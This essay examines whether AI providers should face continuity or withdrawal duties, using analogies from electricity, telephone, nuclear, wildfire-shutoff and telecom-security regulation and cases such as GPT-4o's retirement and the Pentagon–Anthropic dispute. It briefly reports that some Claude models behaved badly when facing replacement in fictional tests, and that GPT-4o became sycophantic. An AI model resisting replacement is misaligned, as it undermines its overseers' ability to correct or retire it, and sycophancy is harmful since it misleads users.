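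In *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that about 4.6% of its 1,987 requests failed with 429 errors even after repeated attempts, although it was well within its quota. Google could have reported 100% availability throughout, though one customer's log isn't enough to establish how common such failures are.

Grid operators ration electricity openly. When demand threatens to exceed supply, they order local power companies to cut off some customers so that the whole system doesn't collapse. The companies try to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods and spare the lines that serve hospitals. During the Texas storm of February 2021, these cuts saved the grid when it was less than five minutes from collapse. But the companies also cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power stations, which made the shortage worse. This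 happened partly because many of those facilities had never registered as critical.

AI providers ration capacity mostly by contract. Anthropic gives customers on its old priority tier precedence over everyone else. In *Rate limits*, it describes its usage limits as "not guaranteed minimums". A hospital on the standard tier therefore has no better claim to capacity than a company generating advertisements on the same tier. Price also affects rationing on the electric grid, but some factories pay less because they have agreed to lose power first.

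A regulator could require providers to publish the order in which they will cut customers off. Providers would first cut work that can wait, such as overnight batches of documents, then free chatbots, and finally services that support listed uses. As the Texas gas facilities showed, the list of uses would have to include the suppliers a hospital depends on, such as the company that runs its patient records, as well as the hospital itself.

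Grid operators can also lower the voltage slightly before cutting anyone off. A provider can similarly send requests to a smaller model, but it should then mark each answer with the version that produced it.

### Would uptime rules favour the largest companies?

Strict uptime rules would probably cost small providers more. Suppose a provider wants to survive the loss of any one data centre without turning customers away. If its centres are the same size:

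spare capacity needed = 1 ÷ (number of data centres − 1)

To keep serving all its customers after losing one data centre, a company with two needs 100% more capacity than its customers use, while a company with six needs 20% more. The largest providers also have more engineers to be on call at night and more money to pay fines. Requiring 99.99% uptime from every provider could drive out some of the competitors that customers could use as a second provider.

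Regulators can avoid much of this by putting the duty on operators that depend on AI. American law requires hospitals to have backup generators and test them regularly, but it doesn't require power companies to supply hospitals without interruption. The generators must generally start supplying the most critical equipment within ten seconds. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI for prescribing could have to show that it can keep working through an outage, with a second model or a manual process. It could buy from two small providers even if neither had an adequate record on its own.

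This moves the cost to the hospital, and a rural hospital may be less able to afford it than an AI startup. A hospital might also decide that buying from the biggest provider is the safest way to satisfy its inspector. No hospital can fix a shared login system, or find out by itself that both its providers use the same network company.

Providers should therefore have some duties of their own. Any provider that sells to operators for listed uses could be required to measure its availability by the regulator's formula, disclose its main shared dependencies and publish its rationing order. A provider could do all of this without a second data centre. The regulator could set an availability target only for providers that many operators depend on, and only for the service they sell for listed uses.

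For that service, 99.9% over a year is a reasonable starting point. Claude for Government exceeded it in both of Anthropic's reports, and OpenAI says its APIs did too. Demanding 99.99% from a single provider would be premature, because one two-hour outage would use up more than two years of allowed downtime. A hospital that needs 99.99% can get close to it by using two providers at 99.9% each, if it can switch between them almost instantly. This holds even if a tenth of their failures are shared.

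## Could a provider be stopped from withdrawing a model?

An uptime target covers a service that the provider means to keep running, but providers also permanently withdraw models that have become too expensive, out of date or unsafe. No American law makes an AI provider ask permission first, so its customers have only their contracts to protect them. Telephone companies do need permission to end a service, and the federal government can order a power plant to keep running after its owner has decided to close it. If Congress regulated AI providers like either industry, a provider might have to keep a model in service against its own judgement.

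### Asking permission to end a phone service

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids a telephone company to "discontinue, reduce, or impair" its service to a community without the FCC's approval. The company first writes to its customers with the closing date, the areas affected and instructions for objecting, according to the FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service*. The FCC's *Procedures for discontinuance, reduction or impairment of service by domestic carriers* (2020) also required it to notify the state's governor and utility commission, and any tribal nation whose land was affected. The company then applies to the FCC, which invites comments. The application is approved automatically on the 31st day unless the FCC steps in. Even a bankrupt company must follow this process.

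The FCC normally lets a company end a service unless customers would have no reasonable substitute or the public would suffer in some other way. It weighs how much the company would lose by continuing, how badly people need the service and the equipment behind it, and whether the alternatives are adequate and affordable.

Companies and customers can disagree about what counts as a substitute. After Hurricane Sandy wrecked Verizon's copper lines on Fire Island, New York, in 2012, the company asked to replace them with a wireless phone service. The service could carry calls, but it didn't work with fax machines or many medical alarms. Residents objected, and Verizon built a fibre network instead. A hospital could have the same complaint about a new model that scores better overall but returns answers the hospital's software can't read.

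The FCC has made it easier for phone companies to stop providing a service. In March 2025 its staff waived some of the paperwork for changing a network, and a year later the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) rewrote much of the procedure. The dominant local phone companies used to wait 60 days for automatic permission, and now every company waits 31. A company can also stop selling old kinds of phone service to new customers without applying, as long as it keeps serving the existing ones. Once the FCC has allowed a company to end a service, the order overrides state rules that interfere. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman said one company reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers.

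A rule modeled on section 214 would work reasonably well for routine retirements of AI models. A provider could close an old version to new customers at once, then apply for permission to switch it off for everyone.

A rule like the FCC's would work badly for an unsafe version of a model. The FCC allows emergency closures, and its 2026 order lets some become permanent, but it designed this exception for storms, stolen cable and other events beyond a company's control. A provider that switched off a model because it gave dangerous drug doses might not qualify, and would then have to leave the model on for a month. The word "impair" could also cause trouble, because a customer could argue that a stricter filter impairs the service.

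The answer would depend largely on whether the law protected the service or each version of the model. If it protected the service, a provider could replace one version with another overnight and claim that it had discontinued nothing. If it protected each version, the regulator would have to consider an application every time a provider wanted to retire one.

### Paying a power plant to stay open

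The owner of a power plant usually needs the grid operator to study a closure, but in much of the United States it doesn't need the operator's consent. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Under PJM's *Generation Deactivation* (2025), an owner gives notice at least two calendar quarters before the one in which it wants to close the plant. In the next quarter, the companies that own the power lines study whether the grid could run reliably without the plant over the following five years. If it couldn't, PJM can order them to build new lines or other equipment.

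That work often takes longer than the notice period. PJM can then ask the owner to keep the plant open in the meantime, but it can't order the owner to. If the owner agrees, it signs a "reliability must-run" contract, and FERC has to approve the price.

Talen Energy wanted to retire its Brandon Shores and Wagner plants, near Baltimore, on 31 May 2025. PJM found that the city's grid would be unreliable without them until new transmission lines were ready. In January 2025 Talen reached a settlement with PJM, Maryland's utility commission, customers and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to run the plants for four more years (Talen Energy, 2025). FERC approved the settlement on 1 May, 30 days before the planned closure (Talen Energy, *FERC Approves Reliability Must Run Settlement Agreement*, 2025).

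The contract is expensive. Talen had asked for $215.8 million a year for the two plants, FERC's trial staff calculated that $97.3 million would cover the cost, and the parties settled on $180 million. By June 2026 the new lines were running late, and PJM wanted the plants for two more years, until May 2031. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, worked out what that would mean:

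6 years × $180 million = $1.08 billion

This is before subtracting what the plants earn in the electricity market. The office says the total is nearly $500 million too high, based on the staff's figure. It also argues that customers will have paid off the plants' remaining value by 2029 and shouldn't keep paying for it afterwards. FERC had approved the higher price as a compromise that brought other benefits. An owner is in a strong position to bargain when it can refuse to stay and its plant has no substitute.

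An AI regulator could use similar contracts for planned retirements. Suppose 400 hospitals need another year to move off an old version, and serving them takes 200 chips that rent for $3 an hour each. The chips would cost about $5.3 million for the year (200 × $3 × 8,760 hours), or about $13,000 per hospital, plus the engineers' time. As the Baltimore contract shows, the hospitals should have a deadline as well as the provider, because the payments continue for as long as the replacement is late.

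Must-run contracts also leave the final decision with the owner. A provider that thought its old version was dangerous could turn the money down.

### When one authority says run and another says stop

The owner of a power plant can't refuse an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. During a war or an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. An emergency can arise from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or power plants, or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led to such orders, 23 of them caused by weather. One order, during a Texas heat wave, applied for four hours on each of two days.

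For its first 80 years, the section had no rule for cases where running a plant would break a different law. This gap became a serious problem in August 2005 at the Potomac River plant, a coal-fired power station in Alexandria, Virginia. Its owner, Mirant, modelled the plant's emissions, found that they pushed pollution in the surrounding air above federal limits, and shut the plant on 24 August. The same day, the utility regulator in Washington, D.C., across the river, asked the Energy Department for an emergency order to reopen it (Federal Register, 2006). Without the plant, central Washington depended on two high-voltage lines.

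The department issued its order on 20 December. The Department of Energy's *Special Environmental Analysis* (2006) says the order required the plant to run in "specific and limited circumstances", to reduce the risk of a blackout while avoiding breaches of the limits where possible. If one of the lines was out of service, the plant had to produce the power Washington needed. At other times it had to stay ready to start without breaching the limits.

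The state's environmental regulator, Virginia DEQ (2006), said it would "neither approve nor sanction" any operation that its models showed would breach air pollution limits. It demanded that the Department of Energy postpone planned maintenance on the power lines until the plant had better pollution controls. In June 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a compliance order under the Clean Air Act, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-07-02*. Mirant had to choose between breaking the emergency order by staying shut and breaking pollution law by running. Virginia later fined the company for a breach that happened while it was under federal orders.

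New power lines ended the conflict. FERC (2006) had ordered PJM and Pepco, the local utility, to write a long-term plan for keeping Washington supplied with electricity and to report on it every month. Pepco finished the lines in 2007, and the plant closed for good in 2012.

In 2015 Congress made emergency orders override federal, state and local environmental rules. A company that breaks one of those rules to comply with an order isn't liable, and it stays protected for what it has already done if a court later overturns the order (PJM, 2024). But an order that conflicts with an environmental rule lasts at most 90 days, though the department can renew it. It may apply only in the hours when the emergency requires it, and the department must keep the environmental harm as low as practicable.

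These limits suit pollution better than they would suit AI. A coal plant that runs for half as many hours emits roughly half as much, so restricting its hours reduces the harm. A model that will explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in its first minute of operation, so restricting who may use it would reduce the harm more than restricting when it runs. The 2015 amendment also covers only environmental rules, so a similar law for AI would have to deal separately with orders from a safety regulator.

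### The orders since May 2025

The Energy Department traditionally waited for a utility, a state or a grid operator to ask for an emergency order. According to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026), the department first acted on its own initiative in May 2025. Consumers Energy had spent years planning to close the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and hundreds of millions of dollars replacing its output. Eight days before the planned closure, the department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

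The department has since renewed that order every time it expired, and issued similar ones for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington state, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operators had asked for any of the orders.

The government's best argument is that demand for electricity is growing fast, partly because of AI data centres, and that a dismantled plant is hard to rebuild. In July 2025 the department projected that, in its worse scenario for supply, expected hours of shortage would rise from 8.1 a year to 817 by 2030. It added that grid operators wouldn't actually let demand outgrow supply by that much. In court, its lawyers said an emergency could include a shortage of power plants and did not have to be imminent (Utility Dive).

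Michigan replied that it had already dealt with the risk. Its utility commission and the regional grid operator had examined the company's plan and found that the new sources would more than replace the old plant.

On 11 September 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the first Campbell order. It held that section 202(c) applies only to a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department "in particular", rather than by the states. States decide which power plants to build and close, and the department can't use an emergency power to replace their long-term planning with its own. The court wrote that the department's interpretation "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the market (Howland, 2026, in *Court rejects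 DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The plant stayed open anyway. The ruling came nearly 16 months after the order it struck down, and by then the sixth order was in force. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists a new order for the plant in Washington state on the day of the ruling, and a seventh order for Campbell on 13 November that runs until February 2027. The department has asked the full court to rehear the case (Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026), and so has a group of states led by West Virginia (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

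Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. At an earlier hearing, the company's lawyer put the cost after income at $43 million, though Michigan and other opponents estimated far more (Canary Media). The company joined the case mainly to make sure it could recover the money from electricity customers.

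No agency has a power like section 202(c) over AI models. The Campbell case suggests that if Congress created one, the law's wording alone would be a weak safeguard, because a 90-day order can expire long before a court rules on it. A provider that wanted to withdraw a dangerous version would need a hearing within days.

### How AI providers retire models

AI providers often retire old models to free up chips and engineers for newer ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model from its API. Other withdrawals have come with much less warning.

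| Withdrawal | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| Windsurf's direct access to Claude, June 2025 | 5 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| A telephone service under the FCC's 2026 rules | At least 31 days after applying |
| A Claude model on Anthropic's API | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's API, February 2026 | About 3 months |

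Business customers generally get more notice than consumers, which is sensible because businesses have software to test. Sixty days could still be tight for a hospital whose doctors must check a replacement model.

Anthropic went beyond notice periods in November 2025, when it promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it, asking about its development and use and recording any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic's reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and models might have interests that matter morally. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement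 less final will give them less reason to do so.

Withdrawing a model is reversible if the provider keeps its weights, unlike demolishing a power plant. This weakens the best argument for compelling a provider to keep a version running, because a mistaken withdrawal could be undone. But Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights doesn't oblige it to bring a model back, and customers can't use a model while it is withdrawn.

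### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Software developers could still use it through the API, but many ChatGPT users were upset. Some had built their working habits around it, and others had become attached to its warm style and described the change as losing a friend. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers would get it back. He later promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

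On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had improved its newer models based on what people liked about GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

The people who wanted GPT-4o back had a reasonable case. They had paid for a service that changed overnight, and OpenAI hadn't asked them whether the replacement was adequate. But some of the users most attached to a model may also be harmed by it. An update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o sycophantic. By the end of that year, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives' delusions or suicides. OpenAI disputed the claims.

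Under a test like the FCC's, OpenAI would probably have got permission to withdraw the model in 2026, when few people used it and several alternatives existed. In August 2025 a regulator might well have refused, or at least delayed the change. It would have had thousands of letters from unhappy users and much less evidence of harm, since most of the lawsuits came later. Under a continuity duty with a public comment period, the regulator would hear from people who know they will lose something, but people whom the model might harm in future are unlikely to write in.

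### Cutting off one customer

A provider can also withdraw a model from a single customer. In 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was withdrawing access to Claude, while everyone else kept theirs. Anthropic said it was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that sell Claude and let its users connect their own Anthropic accounts. After OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through, the startup Cognition bought the company in July, and Windsurf got its access back.

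Section 214 would fit this dispute poorly because it protects service to a community, and Windsurf was one business customer. A duty not to discriminate, like the one Ramzanali and Rajan propose, would fit better. Anthropic's reasons were commercial, so with a longer notice period it would have given up some computing power and some advantage over a rival, but no one would have been put in danger. A provider that catches a customer using its model to attack other companies' computers needs to cut that customer off within the hour. A rule on notice should therefore depend on why the provider is ending access, and should let the provider act at once when it has evidence of misuse.

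### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The biggest dispute so far over who controls an AI service began when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Anthropic's model, Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and Claude went into use on its classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

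In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract if the company refused, and to label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

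The Defense Production Act let the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. The president could probably have used it to make Anthropic keep supplying the Claude it already sold, but it was doubtful that the Act could make Anthropic remove Claude's restrictions. The rules under the Act allowed a supplier to reject an order for something it didn't normally supply, or from a buyer who wouldn't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude retrained to drop its restrictions was a new product, and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have answered that Congress didn't intend to let suppliers avoid a wartime law by writing their objections into a contract. No court has decided the question, because the government never carried out its threat to use the Act.

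Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The president gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that the department relied heavily on the model and had no ready replacement.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, two weeks after it rejected the Campbell order. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear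 the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument that it should control how the military uses a model. Voters elect the people who command the armed forces, and Congress sets the limits on what those forces may do. A company that can veto particular military uses takes some of that authority but answers only to its owners. A commander also can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. The technical worry is realistic too, because a provider can change a model's behavior with an update that customers may not notice for weeks.

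Anthropic had sold a product with published limits to a customer that could have bought a different one. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Anthropic also knows better than its customers where Claude fails, and it said current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep saboteurs out of government systems. If officials can use them against an American company for insisting on its terms, other providers will learn not to disclose their models' faults.

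Both sides could have walked away from the contract, and it is hard to see why the Pentagon needed more than that. The court's reasoning about control could matter for longer than the contract dispute. A provider needs to be able to change or stop its model to repair or withdraw an unsafe version. If that ability counts as a security risk, a provider that wants government work has a reason to give it up. The administration itself wanted unsafe models stopped when it held back Anthropic's newest ones in June.

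Anthropic told the courts that it had already given up much of this control and could not switch off or alter Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's classified systems. That makes sabotage by the company much less likely. It also means that if Anthropic found a dangerous fault in that version, it could only warn the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a risk and might not act on the warning.

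## What do regulators do when an essential service is unsafe?

Regulators of older industries have often dealt with services that were dangerous to keep running and also dangerous to stop. In 2012 a nuclear reactor in Connecticut shut down within hours because its cooling water was slightly too warm. In 2020 Britain decided that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei was a security risk to its mobile networks, and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove it from 5G. How quickly a service stopped usually depended on whether there was already an agreed limit and whether customers had an alternative.

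### Limits that shut a reactor down

Every American reactor's licence contains technical specifications, operating limits that the owner proposes and the NRC approves before the plant starts up. eCFR's *Technical specifications* gives the rule behind them, 10 CFR 50.36. A "safety limit" caps a variable such as pressure, to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. A "limiting condition for operation" is a minimum the plant needs to run safely, such as a certain number of working pumps. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or take a remedial step the specifications allow, usually within a set number of hours.

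The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. Engineers therefore settle what counts as too dangerous before anyone is losing money from a shutdown.

Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was not allowed to use cooling water warmer than 75°F. In August 2012, after the hottest July on record, the water in Long Island Sound was averaging 1.7 degrees above that, according to Press Herald's *Warm seawater forces Conn. nuclear plant shutdown* (2012). The NRC made an emergency change to the licence that let the plant use an average temperature to meet the limit, but the water soon passed the limit on a Saturday night, cooled, and passed it again at 8:30 on Sunday morning, according to an internal NRC email, *Millstone Unit 2 TS Required Shutdown* (Bellamy, 2012). The operators had six hours to stop the reactor producing power and did it in just over five. They decided to complete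 the shutdown even if the water cooled again.

The Day's *Millstone's Unit 2 back in operation* (2012) reported that the reactor stayed off for 12 days, its first shutdown for warm water in 37 years. New England had other power stations, and National Geographic's *Record Warm Water in Long Island Sound Shuts Down Connecticut Nuclear Power* (2012) reported that the outage appeared to have no immediate effect.

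An AI regulator could copy this fairly directly. Before a model's release, the regulator and the provider could agree that certain test results, or the failure of a certain safeguard, would end the model's use in hospitals within six hours, and that the provider would need permission to resume. They would still argue about the limit, but they would do so before 400 hospitals depended on the model.

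Limits can also be wrong for an emergency that nobody foresaw. Until the early 1980s, NRC rules didn't let operators depart from their licences even when safety required it, and the NRC (1982) said this had made operators reluctant to act in emergencies. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), an operator can now take reasonable action that breaks the licence if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously protect them as well. A senior operator at the plant can approve the action without waiting for head office or the NRC.

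The same right would be valuable in AI if Congress imposed a continuity duty. The engineer on call could switch off a dangerous model without waiting for a notice period to end, and explain the decision to the regulator afterwards. As in the nuclear rule, only a danger to the public should justify this, so that a provider couldn't use the right to drop an unprofitable service.

### When the regulator lets a plant keep running

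Shutting down a reactor can itself be risky. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) explains that the agency considers a reactor safest when it is either running at power or fully shut down, and that moving between the two can add risk. NRC's older *Issue 59* compared shutting down with continuing to run while safety equipment was damaged. The result depended largely on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the flow of cooling water to the reactor.

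The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can let a nuclear plant breach a condition of its licence for a short time, normally no more than a few days. The operator has to show that it couldn't reasonably have avoided the problem, that it understands the cause, and that its precautions will offset the extra danger. While the NRC decides, the licence still applies, and so does the deadline for shutting down. The NRC doesn't allow breaches of a safety limit, and it can still punish any violation that led to the request.

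The guidance includes a way to calculate the extra risk:

added chance of core damage = (yearly frequency with the fault − normal yearly frequency) × years of running with the fault

Under the NRC's guideline, which is not a strict limit, running a plant with broken equipment should add no more than 5 in 10 million to the probability of core damage. If a broken pump raised the frequency of core damage from 1 to 4 in 100,000 per year, the plant could run for about six days before reaching that figure.

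In July 2014, the NRC used its discretion to let two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida keep running when their cooling water was too hot. Algae in the plant's cooling canals had multiplied to about 36 times their usual concentration and were absorbing heat from the sun. At 2:54 p.m. on 20 July, the water passed its limit of 100°F, which gave the owner, Florida Power & Light, 12 hours to stop both reactors producing power. Electricity demand in Florida was high, and the reactors were needed to keep the grid's voltage stable. The NRC had given its permission by 6 p.m.

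The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) for Florida Power and Light Company* (2014) limited the permission to ten days. It would end sooner if the water rose above 103°F or cooled enough, if the NRC approved a higher limit, or if the grid no longer needed the reactors. The company promised to check the water temperature at least every hour and to test the plant's heat exchangers at least twice a week instead of once a month.

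Florida Power & Light had calculated that the cooling system would work with water as warm as 104°F, and had asked for that limit ten days before the breach. In late July it asked for another ten days of discretion, according to the NRC (2014). The agency raised the limit to 104°F in August, before the public comment period had ended, citing grid reliability among its reasons for acting quickly (Federal Register, 2014). Union of Concerned Scientists' *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water* agrees that the change didn't compromise safety margins, but says the faster review left less time for public notice and comment. The NRC also raised Millstone's limit to 80°F in 2014.

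Both original limits were probably lower than they needed to be, and the engineers could show how much lower by calculating how well the heat exchangers would work. An AI provider whose customers couldn't do without its model would also ask for a higher limit, but with much weaker evidence that the higher limit was safe.

Turkey Point is still a good template for an exception. Permission to keep using a flawed model should come with a second, absolute limit, extra checks and an end date. The NRC's reason for caution about shutdowns applies less well to AI, because switching off a model doesn't strain it. The danger is entirely to customers, so a regulator would have to ask customers such as hospitals about the risks and couldn't rely on the provider's engineers.

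### Cutting the power to prevent fires

High winds can knock down power lines, which can start fires. In November 2018 a worn transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later.

A utility can prevent such fires by switching off its lines before a windstorm, but it isn't obvious that the law should allow this. Section 451 of California's Public Utilities Code requires utilities to provide the service needed for the public's safety, health, comfort and convenience. That could mean keeping the power on for someone who uses a breathing machine, or shutting off a line that might start a fire in that person's town. A California Senate (2019) committee paper called the choice a dilemma, with a safety concern on each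 side.

In 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) rejected a shut-off plan from San Diego Gas & Electric, but in 2012 it confirmed that the company could cut power when safety required it. In July 2018 it extended the shut-off rules to all of the state's investor-owned electric utilities. The utility decides when to cut power without prior approval, and the CPUC reviews the decision afterwards. *A (Dangerous) New Normal* (2021), a law review article, argues that such broad authority undermines the legal duty to provide safe and reliable service.

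KMJ reported that guidelines from May 2019 allow utilities to cut power only as a last resort and require them to explain why they preferred it to other measures. A utility that has neglected its lines for years may still meet this test, because when a storm is two days away it no longer has time to bury them or clear the trees around them. Similarly, an AI provider that never built a working rollback could truthfully say that it had no option but to switch off its whole service. A regulator should therefore check that companies have alternatives well before an emergency.

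On 9 October 2019 PG&E began what was then the largest deliberate power cut in California's history. It cut off more than 700,000 customer accounts, serving nearly two million people, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages*. A later cut that month affected more than 900,000 accounts. The CPUC's president told the company to aim to restore power within 12 hours, instead of its existing goal of 48.

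PG&E handled the cuts badly. Its website was down for most of one cut, and its outage maps were inaccurate. The CPUC found that over three cuts the company gave no advance warning to about 50,000 customers, or to 1,100 customers in a programme for people with medical needs. In 2021 a judge at the commission penalised PG&E $106 million, but subtracted $86 million it had already credited to customers' bills. Of the remaining $20 million, $6.4 million went to customers with medical needs in the affected areas. The state's Public Advocates Office had asked for nearly $166 million, partly because PG&E had failed to notify hospitals and fire departments (ABC10, 2020).

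That penalty was for cutting the power without proper warning. The CPUC separately found in June 2021 that the utilities had not properly weighed the harm from the shutoffs against the risk of fire. Until they improved, it barred them from charging customers for revenue lost during later shutoffs. PG&E later faced another $12 million in fines and Southern California Edison faced $10 million, according to ABC30's *PG&E, 2 other California companies fined millions of dollars for power shutoffs*.

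To shut off only the dangerous lines, a utility has to know which ones they are. On 23 October 2019, PG&E shut off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line running because the forecast wind was below its threshold for shutting off that type of line. State investigators later blamed equipment on that line for the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. An AI provider that withdrew a faulty model only from the uses it considered riskiest could likewise leave the model running in a dangerous one.

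The most useful part of this precedent for AI is that the company can stop service first and answer for the decision later. It has a separate duty to warn people, which the regulator can enforce with fines. But forecasters can usually predict a windstorm days ahead, whereas an AI provider may have only hours to act after learning of a serious flaw. It would have little chance to warn anyone unless it already had an up-to-date list of the hospitals that use the model and whom to call at each.

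### Removing Huawei from phone networks

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply a limited share of the country's 5G equipment. It reversed the decision in July, after US sanctions cut Huawei off from American semiconductor technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer manage the security of Huawei's products once their supply chain changed. British inspectors had earlier found poor engineering in Huawei's software but did not attribute it to the Chinese state, and Huawei denied being a threat.

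In the UK, a minister can order phone companies to stop using a supplier's equipment if the minister considers this necessary for national security. Parliament created the power in 2021, and the government used it against Huawei in October 2022, sending orders to 35 companies. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists an immediate ban on new Huawei equipment in 5G and deadlines for removing or limiting the rest.

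| Requirement | Original target | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei from sites significant to national security | January 2023 | 28 January 2023 |
| Remove it from the core of the network | January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Limit it to 35% of the full-fibre broadband network | July 2023 | 31 October 2023 |
| Remove it from 5G entirely | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The core directs a network's traffic and manages customers' connections, so it is one of the most sensitive parts. The government gave companies 11 more months to remove Huawei equipment from it, the longest extension it allowed. The pandemic and supply shortages had put some companies behind, and the government accepted that holding a few of them to the original dates could cause outages. BT's chief executive had given the same warning, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core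 gear*. BT missed even the later deadline for the core because some of its older mobile services still ran through Huawei equipment at the start of 2024.

Jowitt reports that Vodafone, EE and Three had said they needed at least five years, and ideally seven, to remove the equipment. Operators also warned that removal could add as much as £2 billion in costs and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. O2 avoided most of the problem because it had chosen Ericsson and Nokia for its 5G equipment from the start.

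The United States had trouble paying for its own removal programme. In 2020 Congress agreed to reimburse small phone companies for replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. It provided $1.9 billion, but the approved claims came to nearly $5 billion, so the FCC could at first pay only about 40% of each. Companies had a year to finish after their first payment, but the FCC repeatedly gave them six-month extensions. Some companies warned that they might have to shut down parts of their rural networks. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in December 2024.

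Outsiders can't easily tell whether the British companies are keeping to their schedule. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, for a list of any breaches by the four largest mobile companies. Ofcom replied that it reports on the companies' progress to the minister but doesn't hold such a list (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). A public record of missed deadlines would put more pressure on companies that were running late.

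A slow removal like this can make sense when the danger is possible future sabotage and a rushed replacement would certainly cut people off from the service. Governments could face a similar choice with AI if they came to distrust a Chinese open-weight model that hospitals run on their own computers. They could ban new installations immediately and remove the model from the most sensitive uses first. Slow removal would be a bad precedent to follow for a model that is already giving out instructions for a nerve agent, because every day of delay would add to the harm.

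### The Aliso Canyon gas store

Aliso Canyon, on the edge of Los Angeles, is an old oil field where Southern California Gas stores natural gas underground. On 23 October 2015, workers discovered a leak in a well drilled in 1953. The company took nearly four months to seal it. By then, about 100,000 tonnes of methane had escaped and more than 8,000 households had temporarily moved out, many after suffering headaches, nausea and nosebleeds.

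State regulators stopped the operator of the Aliso Canyon gas storage field from adding more gas, but kept 15 billion cubic feet there in reserve, out of a capacity of about 86 billion, because the field supplied 17 power stations around Los Angeles. The region relied on those stations more after the San Onofre nuclear plant closed. In April 2016 state energy agencies, the grid operator and the city's utility warned that without the field's gas the area could have up to 14 days of power cuts that summer.

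The power cuts did not happen. Customers used less electricity at peak times, and utilities installed large batteries within months. The warning may still have been reasonable, since the weather could have been worse, but the episode shows that a region can reduce its dependence quickly.

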